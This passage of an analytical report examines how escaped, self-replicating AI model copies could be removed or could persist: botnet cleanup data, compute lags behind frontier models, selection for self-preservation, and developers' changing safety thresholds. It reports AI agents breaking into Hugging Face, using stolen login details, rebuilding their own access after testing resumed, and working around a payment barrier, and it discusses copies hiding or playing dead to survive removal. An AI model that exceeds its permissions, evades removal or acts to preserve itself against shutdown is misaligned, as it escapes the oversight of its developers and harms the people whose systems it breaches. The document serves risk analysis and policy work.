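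US lawmakers have proposed making such a switch compulsory. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, but it would not cover downloaded or stolen weights.

### Accounts, servers and payments

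A company that sells access to a model can cut off an account in minutes if it can tell the agent from a paying customer, which is hard when the agent uses stolen login details. An agent may also have several accounts to fall back on. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent found 14 working sets of users' login details in a single public dataset, so cancelling one set would have achieved little.

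Hosting companies are better placed to remove copies that hold their own weights, because they control the machines. They can see how much a server computes and how much data it sends, and they can switch it off without the customer's help. They can therefore shut down the most capable copies, which need servers with many chips.

Closing an account works best when the copy itself holds the account. OpenAI's agents did some of their work from inside an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. They had broken into the application, but Modal's own platform remained secure. The agents had no Modal account to close, so Modal would have had to interrupt an innocent customer's service or separate the agents' activity from the customer's.

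Action by payment companies takes effect more slowly, since a copy that has paid in advance can keep running until the next bill. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an email address. It then found a free email service and carried on, so the payment barrier only delayed it. Computing power is harder to get for free, so blocking payment should be more effective at stopping a copy from renting a server.

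### Internet providers and device owners

The best measurements of removal from homes come from Mirai, a botnet of routers, cameras and other household devices that first spread in 2016. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. They randomly assigned customers with infected devices to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, emailed the second and told the third nothing for 14 days. Quarantine blocked almost all internet access apart from 41 approved sites and showed customers how to remove the infection.

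If a fraction f of devices is clean after 14 days, the average removal rate per day is

d = −ln(1 − f)/14

The table applies this formula to the three groups and to three others that the researchers observed without random assignment.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Removal rate per day | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined, improved instructions | 40 | 92% | 0.18 | 26 hours |
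| Quarantined, standard instructions (observed) | 97 | 88% | 0.15 | 27 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 0.10 | 74 hours |
| Not notified | 43 | 74% | 0.10 | 66 hours |
| Cheaper sister brand, not notified (observed) | 61 | 74% | 0.10 | 51 hours |
| Business customers, not notified (observed) | 62 | 58% | 0.06 | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference, while quarantine nearly doubled the removal rate. In the invented population used earlier, where each copy makes 0.20 new copies a day, raising daily removals per copy from 0.10 to 0.18 would lengthen the doubling time from about a week to about five weeks.

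Cleanup was faster at first than the average suggests, and slower later. After five days, 88 per cent of the quarantined devices were clean, against 60 per cent of those whose owners had not been notified. From then on, both groups lost only about 5 per cent of their remaining infections per day, although this figure is based on only a few customers. If those rates continued, a quarantined device would on average stay infected for 4.7 days and cause 0.95 new infections, so the infected population would slowly shrink. However, 0.95 is so close to the threshold of one that quarantine might not be enough to stop growth.

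A provider can only quarantine the infections it knows about. This one relied on a daily feed from a security charity, which on a typical day listed about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' broadest sensor detected. If only one infected customer in ten goes into quarantine, the average removal rate stays at about 0.10. Better detection would raise this rate more than better instructions, which had no statistically significant effect in the study. Providers also have weak incentives to expand quarantine. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian calls it effective but costly, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not the provider's customers.

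Most infections disappeared even when nobody told the owner. This is probably partly because Mirai stays only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. AI copies are unlikely to share this weakness, because a copy would normally keep its gigabytes of weights in permanent storage and could restart from there.

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, is a better guide to malware that survives a restart. In 2009 defenders took over the internet addresses it used to receive orders, and its makers abandoned it. Asghari and colleagues found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected. If the worm started from five to ten million machines, the number of infected machines fell by only about 0.1 per cent a day. This is a net rate, since the worm kept infecting new machines, but it is about a hundredth of the removal rate for Mirai when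 nobody notified the owner.

The difference matters a great deal for a model split across fifteen TV boxes, because the model stops when it loses any one of them. At Mirai's removal rate of 0.10 per box per day, a group without spares would last about 16 hours on average. That is less time than the researchers estimate it would take to install a model on one new host, so the population would die out. At 0.001, the group would last about two months, long enough to make several successors.

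Çetin and colleagues also found that only 5 of 97 quarantined customers had another Mirai infection in the following five months. This low rate is encouraging, but the researchers could not explain it. In their laboratory, vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within minutes of being cleaned, and many customers had tried irrelevant remedies such as running antivirus software on a PC.

### What came back after botnet takedowns

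Police usually attack a botnet through the servers that control it, because seizing a few servers is quicker than cleaning millions of devices. The most complete success was against Emotet, a botnet that spread by email and had infected about 1.6 million computers, according to the US Justice Department. Police in eight countries seized its servers in January 2021 and used them in April to send infected computers an update that removed the malware. By November, new versions of Emotet were spreading.

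Kimwolf, the botnet of roughly two million devices that Zhou and Freeman used as their model, had a similar history. Its operators began infecting Android TV boxes around August 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks. Defenders took down some of its control servers in December, and on 3 February 2026 Palo Alto Networks found a new version with a function the operators had added in response. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in March the United States, Canada and Germany seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf and three related botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, and that Canadian police arrested the alleged operator in May.

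The arrest may matter more than the seizures, because botnets like these need people to repair and direct them. Conficker did little once its makers were gone, even with a million machines still infected. AI copies with their own weights might keep acting after losing contact with an operator, since each could decide what to do next. If they were as hard to clean up as Conficker, they could keep doing harm for years.

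### Harder and easier to remove than ordinary malware

Copies that can write their own code may also recover faster. Kimwolf's operators took up to two months to respond to the December takedown, while OpenAI's agents restored their internet access and message board within about a day after testing resumed. But those agents ran on a leading developer's hardware and used an enormous amount of reasoning. A copy producing 25,000 words a day on household devices would need much longer to solve the same problem, and a small model might not solve it at all.

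Having no central server protects copies only if they can manage without one. Copies that download better models, share notes or take directions from a larger model need a place to do so, and defenders can look for it. Cooperation also makes copies easier to notice, even when no defender is looking for them. OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through the internal service they were using that it crashed on 4 July, which set off an alert the next day.

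Size is the clearest disadvantage for AI copies. Mirai's program is far smaller than a megabyte, whereas each TV box in Anthropic's experiment had to hold about 1.7 gigabytes of the model. An internet provider might not notice the download, since streaming a film can use more data. It would be more likely to notice a TV box sending gigabytes to other homes, because few owners would use one that way.

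Heavy computation would also stand out more on a smart oven than on a rented GPU server, but hosting companies have staff who watch their servers, while hardly anyone watches an oven. People are therefore often least likely to check the places where a copy would look most unusual.

Large copies on rented servers should be easier to remove than ordinary malware if hosting companies cooperate, because the copies are few and expensive, and the companies can easily switch them off. Small copies on household devices could be harder to remove if they survive restarts and can work without an operator. Nobody has measured removal rates for either kind.

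### When ordinary takedown is not enough

Governments might consider more drastic measures if copies spread worldwide and ordinary takedown failed. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, a US research institute, Vermeer examined three measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach. These were damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shutting down the global internet, and deploying a specialised AI system against the rogue one.

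An internet shutdown would stop copies from spreading between sites, but those with their own weights could keep running and start spreading again when the connection returned. It would also stop defenders from sending security updates. An electromagnetic pulse would destroy equipment that had nothing to do with the copies. If the copies were running a botnet that sends spam or commits fraud, either measure would do far more harm than the copies themselves. A specialised AI would be easier to direct at the copies alone, but it would have to find and enter the same scattered devices that defenders already struggle to clean.

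Officials would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that simulated a US National Security Council meeting during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because the answer would shape the international response. The July incident suggests that identification could take days even in a fairly easy case. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a worried customer. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

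Safety filters may also prevent defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack. According to The Record, Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' filters blocked the work. The team switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines.

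## How far escaped copies lag behind frontier systems

Hugging Face's security team ended up investigating the attack with a model that an escaped copy could also have run. Defenders usually have something better. Sceptics on AI safety forums make that advantage part of a broader argument that escaped copies would stay too weak to matter much:

1. Escaped copies have to rent, steal or hijack their computing power, so they have far less of it than a leading developer.
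2. They spend much of their effort on earning money, hiding and replacing lost copies.
3. To stay relevant, they must improve as fast as the best systems do, but they cannot afford to train successors that good.
4. If they grow large enough to spend serious money, they have to deceive the police and anyone else who might notice.
5. The people trying to remove them can use better models than the copies have.

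The sceptics accept that superintelligent systems could overcome these obstacles. Among models of roughly human ability, they worry more about those that people deploy on purpose than about escaped copies. While escaped copies struggle to survive, companies will be running millions of other models. Some of those may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and companies will give some of them sensitive work such as AI research. A misaligned model doing such work could influence its successors from inside the developer, using the developer's own chips.

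### Forty chips against a data centre

Copies on household devices would have far less computing power than frontier systems. Zhou and Freeman's hypothetical botnet of two million TV boxes would have the power of about 40 H100 chips. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, so matching it would take 2,500 such botnets, or five billion TV boxes. Copies that rent servers could do better. One per cent of reported cybercrime losses could fund 3,800 small copies, which together would have nearly 4 per cent as many chips as Colossus.

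The shortage limits escaped copies most when they try to train a successor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 (a figure it labels speculative) and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The formula that *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) applies to the tiny Qwen3-0.6B gives about 1.3 × 10^23. The table shows how long each training run would take if every chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum.

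| Computing power | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 H100s (two million TV boxes) | 131 years | 11.5 years | 94 days |
| 3,800 H100s (1 per cent of reported losses) | 17 months | 44 days | 1 day |
| 100,000 H100s (Colossus in 2024) | 19 days | 40 hours | 54 minutes |

The training times for the TV boxes are far too short, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than home connections allow. A botnet of household devices therefore could not train a competitive successor.

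The figures for 3,800 chips are less favourable to the sceptics' case. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5 came out, with under a tenth of the training compute, so catching up takes much less compute than leading. At November rental prices, Kimi K2.5's training run would cost about $12 million. But the chips would have to be in one place, and a customer who wants thousands of them at once can't easily stay anonymous. The copies would also need training data and extra compute for earlier experiments. Some participants in the forum debate reply that copies skilled in machine learning would do their own research and have no human employees for the authorities to track. Doing their own research would help the copies with ideas and code, but they would still need to get the chips.

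### Borrowing progress from open-weight developers

An escaped copy that keeps its original weights falls further behind as frontier systems improve. If other people release better open-weight models, the copy can narrow the gap without training a successor. It can replace itself with the newest of these models, and it is then only as far behind the frontier as that model is.

In general ability, the best open-weight models are three or four months behind the frontier. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in 2025 and at four months, or 8 points on its index, in May 2026. The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on its release in early November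 and 93 days behind on 3 December, and the lag will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

The lag is longer for hacking, which copies on hijacked machines depend on. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the next version.

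The seven-month figure is probably the better guide to replication, which also takes many steps that depend on each other. In one 32-step attack that AISI simulated, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it handles long tasks badly.

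Published scores may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose data is private. Models can learn the answers to public tests during training. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in public code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so such recall may not explain why the lag is longer on private tests.

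Many copies couldn't run the best open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports November scores on an index by the company Artificial Analysis: 65 for the best closed model, 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 20 for Qwen 3.8-27B, which often fits on a personal computer. A copy on a single cheap chip is therefore much further behind than a copy on a large server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, but a TV box has far less memory than such a card.

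The supply of better open-weight models could also slow. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened Chinese companies' access to chips and American developers have made it harder to distil their models (train other models on their output). Escaped copies that rely on Chinese releases would then fall further behind too.

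A copy that replicates in order to preserve itself has reasons not to switch models. The new model has different weights and may not share the old one's goals, so the original would in effect be giving up its server to a different model. The new model might also refuse to continue. Neither problem would matter to a criminal who wants the copies to make money. Refusals are a small obstacle in any case, since Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its ordinary abilities, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

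### What a constant lag means

Escaped copies that stay four months behind the best models still become more capable. In April they can do what the best models could do in December, and by August they can do what the best models could do in April. Capabilities can change a lot in less than four months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 16 per cent in Palisade's copying tests, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, scored 81 per cent. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, though nobody has published its results on Palisade's test.

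In July AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one test of attacks on browser software, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. The test measures a narrow skill, and the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. Irregular's broader test suggests a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but Help Net Security reports that closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

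The lag gives lasting protection only where the copies' targets or competitors also improve. A TV box that nobody updates will be no harder to break into next year, so copies will get better at breaking into it however far they trail the frontier. But customers can switch to a better model as soon as one appears, and banks can use better models to detect fraud. Copies with a constant lag could therefore get steadily better at spreading through neglected devices without getting any better at earning money legitimately.

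### A model that escapes with no lag

These lags don't apply to a model that copies itself out of a leading developer. Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score with private models before they release anything that good, so an escaped model could be better than any public model. Only its developer would then have an equal model to use against it, unless the developer shared that model with other defenders. Going by the hacking figures, open-weight models would catch up in about four to seven months if the escaped model didn't improve. The hypothetical population that doubles every week would double about 17 times in four months.

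A very large model is unlikely to multiply at that rate, because each new copy might have to rent about 20 scarce servers. So the most capable escaped model could be one of the slowest to spread. It might have more computing power if it stayed on the developer's own systems as a rogue deployment, which is closer to the danger that the sceptics rank higher. The two dangers are linked, though, because a misaligned model that people deployed on purpose could later copy itself elsewhere.

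### Harm from a few capable copies

A small population of escaped copies can still do serious damage if each copy is dangerous enough, and better hacking skills make each copy more dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has millions of users, so one copy with such an attack could do more harm than thousands of copies sending spam.

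But people can download GLM-5.3 and do the same thing themselves, without any model replicating. Escaped copies add to the harm only if they do things people wouldn't have done, or carry on after the people responsible have stopped or gone to prison. This supports the sceptics' view that replication may be a small part of the danger from capable models, but it gives no reason to expect the copies to be harmless.

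### Survival and better-equipped defenders

How much effort copies spend on survival depends mostly on their hardware. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so a copy on a good server that makes one successor every five days would spend less than 1 per cent of its time on copying. Earning money to rent the server would take much longer. Running on a group of TV boxes would require no rent, but a single installation could take days, which would leave little capacity for self-improvement.

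The lag gives defenders more time as well as better models. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before comparable open-weight models appear. A company that installs updates promptly can do a lot to protect itself in four to seven months, but the owners of machines that were still infected with Conficker after six years would probably not use the time.

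A fix can also help attackers if users receive it late. The Firefox attacks were based on security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders with better models may find a flaw first, but they have to get the fix onto users' machines before a weaker model can identify the flaw from the fix.

Attackers can also make up for weaker models with more attempts. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, against roughly $85 with either version of Claude Opus it used for comparison. A copy could therefore afford nearly two GLM-5.2 runs for the price of one Opus run. However, more runs would not help with a step that the model always fails. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in these simulations than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking.

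### Whether copies would evolve

Copies might also improve through natural selection. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a researcher who worked at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argued in 2024 that this would eventually cause people to lose control of AI. In his account, once the weights of a self-supporting model are public, people can share them on networks where nobody can delete them, and the model can spread again if it survives in just one place. The number of copies may level off, as with an endemic virus, but the copies that best avoid removal leave the most successors. Over time, the copies should become more capable and better at preserving themselves, for instance by playing dead when somebody tries to remove them.

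Segerie thinks selection would shape the copies' goals too. He gave a 60 per cent chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if models could replicate, adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown. He expected the earliest versions to be crude enough that people could stop them, and worried more about the next generation.

One of the sceptics replied that the argument from natural selection was fairly weak. Hintze, who studies artificial life, gives a reason to agree in the simplest case, where a model replicates by copying its file of weights. Evolution needs heritable differences between parents and offspring, but a computer copies the file exactly, so the model doesn't evolve, however many copies it makes.

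Hintze tested several ways to introduce variation, mostly with tiny models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. In one experiment, each model wrote out a program that trained its successor, and mistakes in the writing acted as mutations. In a population of 100, selection raised the share of offspring that were exact copies from 5.5 to 92 per cent over 16 generations. But more accurate copying leaves less variation for selection to work on.

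Random changes to the weights themselves did worse. Average performance on a simple task rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent and then stalled, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. In twelve other populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that caused mutations, and the models went back to copying themselves exactly.

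A lineage did adapt well when Hintze made most changes fall in the part of the program that performed the task. It reached a perfect score after 107 steps. The parts that selection did not act on decayed, including some of the replication code.

Breeding useful language models by training each one on its parent's output would be slow and expensive. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B teach a new model of the same design, which trained on 2 billion tokens of the parent's output. This takes about two days on an H200 GPU. On benchmarks, the new model beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. A population of 100 models with five times as much training would take about four and a half years on one high-end gaming GPU. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more of what the first one knew.

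The remaining method, which Hintze did not test, would take less compute. A model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further on material that it inherits and alters. Hintze calls this Lamarckian, after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

Segerie's case depends only partly on changes to the weights. Copies also carry instructions, agent software and notes, and in Anthropic's experiment the inherited notes made later instances more successful. If copies with more cautious notes last longer, such notes will become more common.

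Selection can also choose between models that already differ. Suppose 1 per cent of a population runs a model whose copies grow at 0.12 a day, while the rest grow at 0.10. The faster model makes up half the population after

ln 99 / (0.12 − 0.10) = 230 days

and nearly all of it in the end. Change then stops until a new variant arrives, which open-weight developers may well supply.

No experiment has shown such changes building on each other over many generations outside a controlled setting. Selection for self-preservation is the more plausible part of Segerie's argument, because a few lines of notes could be enough to make a copy hide. Notes can't make a model much more intelligent than its weights allow, so to become much more intelligent, the copies would still need training they can't easily afford or a better model from someone else.

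## Why developers gave the risk lower priority

The sceptics rank escaped copies below misaligned models that companies deploy on purpose, and the largest developers have also given escaped copies lower priority in their safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each adopted a threshold for replication or for early signs of it. By the end of April 2025, all three had dropped these thresholds, but each had one for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research.

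### OpenAI's thresholds in 2023 and 2025

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated four kinds of risk from Low to Critical. One of them, Model Autonomy, was Critical if a model could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, copy its own weights out despite prevailing security measures, or carry out AI research without human help. OpenAI reasoned that a model that could replicate this way would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

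OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the risk was High or lower, so a Critical rating ruled out both. The lower levels gave some warning, since Medium already covered a model that could acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server or completing a freelance job. The word "profitably" in the definition of Critical also put that level close to the point at which copies earn enough to cover their server costs and can begin to multiply.

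Version 2 of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April and divides Model Autonomy into separate parts.

| Ability | Level in 2023 | Treatment in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving profitably and replicating | Critical | Research Category, with no threshold |
| Copying its own weights out past current security | Critical | No entry of its own, but Cybersecurity covers part of it |
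| Fully autonomous AI research | Critical | Tracked Category (AI Self-improvement), Critical level |
| Major machine-learning work on a company's own code | High | Tracked Category (AI Self-improvement), High level with a new definition |

For a Tracked Category, OpenAI tests each major new model before release and sets thresholds that trigger safeguards. For a Research Category, it promises to work on better tests and a better threat model (an account of how the ability could lead to harm), and to publish summaries where feasible. Its internal Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the findings.

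The policy also lists a possible response if a model turns out to be able to replicate autonomously, which is to make replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then start writing thresholds and safeguards, whereas under the 2023 policy the finding would have triggered existing ones. If tests had already missed the ability for some time, writing them would add a further delay.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has tested for autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomes the Research Categories but points out that OpenAI promises to publish test results only for Tracked Categories. The critique adds that it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure the abilities in the Research Categories.

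OpenAI treated the parts differently because it considered self-improvement a distinct risk that was plausible, new and potentially impossible to remedy. It judged the threat models for replication and for long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without direction) "not yet sufficiently mature", though both could qualify later. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI published the same day, described Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations. These reasons concern how well OpenAI understood replication and could test for it, and OpenAI did not claim that the harm would be small.

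### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic acted earlier, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model succeeded on half of a set of autonomy tasks, which Anthropic treated as an early sign of self-replication. Anthropic deliberately set this threshold low, and expected that a model that reached it would still be unlikely to survive in the real world or steal its own weights.

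In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its autonomous replication threshold with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint meant more testing and faster preparation, but did not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. The same revision added thresholds for automating AI research.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 came closest to describing a population of models that could grow. Its autonomy level covered a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision dropped that level. It kept thresholds for machine-learning research and added levels for the reasoning a model would need to undermine human control. The risk those new levels address is closer to sabotage inside a company than to survival outside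 it.

### Replication against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not publish an assessment of replication against each criterion, but there is now enough evidence to attempt one.

A risk counts as plausible if somebody can identify a causal path by which the ability could lead to severe harm. Replication meets this criterion because OpenAI identified such a path in 2023. The Palisade and Anthropic experiments now document much of the path, although the evidence was thinner in April 2025. The last part, from many copies to severe harm, is still supported mostly by argument.

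Measurement is a bigger problem. OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, but RepliBench, which came out in the same month as version 2, measures only the ability to replicate. Whether copies multiply also depends on how much they can earn, how long hosting companies leave their accounts open and how quickly people clean infected devices. A test of the model alone can't measure any of these. This gap is the strongest support for OpenAI's claim that the threat model was immature.

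However, OpenAI accepts similar gaps in its Tracked Categories, where automated tests measure proxies for the dangerous ability. The High level for self-improvement is also hard to measure: a model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. If OpenAI can use proxies for self-improvement, it could use them for replication.

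Severity is the criterion that autonomous replication is most likely to fail. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if escaped copies caused all the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2024, $16.6 billion, they would need about twelve years at that rate to do $200 billion of damage. In the invented population used earlier, a year without detection amounts to about 3 million copy-days, so each copy would have to do roughly $67,000 of damage a day to reach $200 billion in that year.

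Copies that live on fraud therefore fall well short of the threshold, while copies that attacked hospitals or power grids might not. This result depends heavily on where OpenAI set the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote later to comply with Californian and European law, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. If each copy in the invented population did $10,000 of damage a day and the copies were detected after 60 days, the damage would total about $1.2 billion. If all of it counted as one incident, it would be severe under the later document, but it would be less than a hundredth of the $200 billion used above.

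A risk is net new only if people could not have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021. Criminals already ran botnets of a million machines by then, so another botnet that sends spam would not qualify. But OpenAI's criterion also includes who causes the harm and at what cost. Nothing in 2021 was equivalent to a population of AI copies that nobody directs and that keeps adapting after the police have arrested whoever started it. Replication meets the criterion in that case, but it is doubtful that it does when a gang merely uses the copies as better malware.

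The last criterion fits replication badly because the same population of copies can fail it in its first week and meet it six months later. Harm meets the criterion if people feel it immediately, or if it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. Copies that take days to double do no sudden damage, so they qualify only once nobody can feasibly remove them. Removing one copy from a rented server is easy, but nobody can quickly clean two million household devices.

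OpenAI's criterion classifies each kind of harm as either remediable or not. But whether compounding harm can be remedied depends on how early defenders notice it, and they will probably notice late if tests missed the capability. A company that asks whether the harm could be remedied should therefore also ask how long its tests might miss the capability.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a similar point about persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that people's ability to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out. But he thinks a very persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, even if the harm were gradual and, in theory, fixable. With replication, the difficulty would be that many owners have to act.

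### Harm that belongs to another category

OpenAI narrows the risk in its definition of the Research Category, before it applies any criteria. The category covers a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Harm from a copy that uses cybersecurity ability to break into its next machine therefore falls under Cybersecurity, and harm from one that uses self-improvement ability to train a better successor falls under self-improvement.

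OpenAI's definition leaves out hijacked machines, which cost no rent, and better successors, which could make every copy more dangerous. It mainly covers copies that rent servers and pay for them through lawful work or scams that need no hacking. On the evidence so far, this is an expensive way to spread. The risk therefore looks bounded partly because of how OpenAI defined the category.

There is a reasonable case for not having a separate replication threshold. If two categories covered the same harm, OpenAI would have to assess it twice, and a model that can hack well needs strong safeguards whether or not it replicates. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A separate replication threshold might therefore have added little protection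 in Astra's case.

The exclusion is more worrying for weaker models. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice. Many household devices are not hardened. A small model that could spread only through such devices might fall below the High level, and its harm would not count as replication either, because it spreads by hacking. OpenAI could close this gap by reading the second part of the definition broadly, but the wording does not require it to.

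A model might also combine enough skill at hacking, fraud and running servers to keep a population of copies going without reaching High in any Tracked Category. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact.

These gaps matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights. OpenAI says such a release can require a new assessment, and that its tests should then account for people training the model further. But that assessment sets thresholds only for the three Tracked Categories. A model below High in all three could pass without a result for replication, and OpenAI could not recall it if a later test showed that it could replicate autonomously.

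### Stated reasons and likely ones

OpenAI said that the threat model was immature and that self-improvement deserved separate treatment. Other reasons have to be inferred from the policies and from what people in the field have written, and some are better supported than others.

The best-supported explanation is that developers came to see automated AI research as the larger danger. OpenAI wrote that a major acceleration of research could bring new abilities faster than its oversight could handle, and could threaten human control of the system. This concern fits the sceptics' argument that escaped copies would have too little computing power to keep up with the best systems.

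METR has also shifted its emphasis. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers, includes loss-of-control thresholds for AI research and sabotage but none for replication in general. The sabotage threshold does cover a model that weakens security so that it can escape, or that sets up a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. METR cautions that the draft does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal policy.

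A larger danger elsewhere is a good reason to spend more effort there, but a weaker reason to have no replication threshold, since OpenAI's 2023 policy covered both.

Some researchers also think the field misunderstood what ARA was for. In the 2024 forum debate, one sceptic wrote that researchers had introduced it mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracked other dangers and was more concrete and easier to measure, but that people then began to treat it as a danger in its own right. The sceptic also said that "Paul" had expressed regret about this. This is most likely Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, but the comment gives only a first name and the remark is second-hand.

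This account is plausible but incomplete. Kinniment and colleagues did use ARA to measure autonomy, but they also warned that copies able to pay for more copies could do serious harm. If ARA was mainly a measure of autonomy, developers had good reason to replace it once they had better ones. That would explain Anthropic's checkpoint for software tasks, but it would not show that escaped copies are harmless.

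The risk's overlap with hacking is another likely reason, because OpenAI included that overlap in its definition. OpenAI also partly gave difficulty of measurement as a reason when it described its Tracked Categories as areas with mature evaluations.

Commercial pressure is harder to establish. OpenAI updated the policy just before it released o3, and reports that o3 and o4-mini were the first models launched under version 2. Neither reached High in any of the three Tracked Categories. The company said it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep pace, which gives it a reason to prefer a short list of categories. Version 2 also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the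 rival.

However, there is no sign that the old threshold blocked or delayed a product. Black and colleagues found no credible threat of self-replication in the leading models they tested that spring. A company might still prefer to remove a threshold before it becomes expensive, so the timing is compatible with commercial pressure but doesn't prove it.

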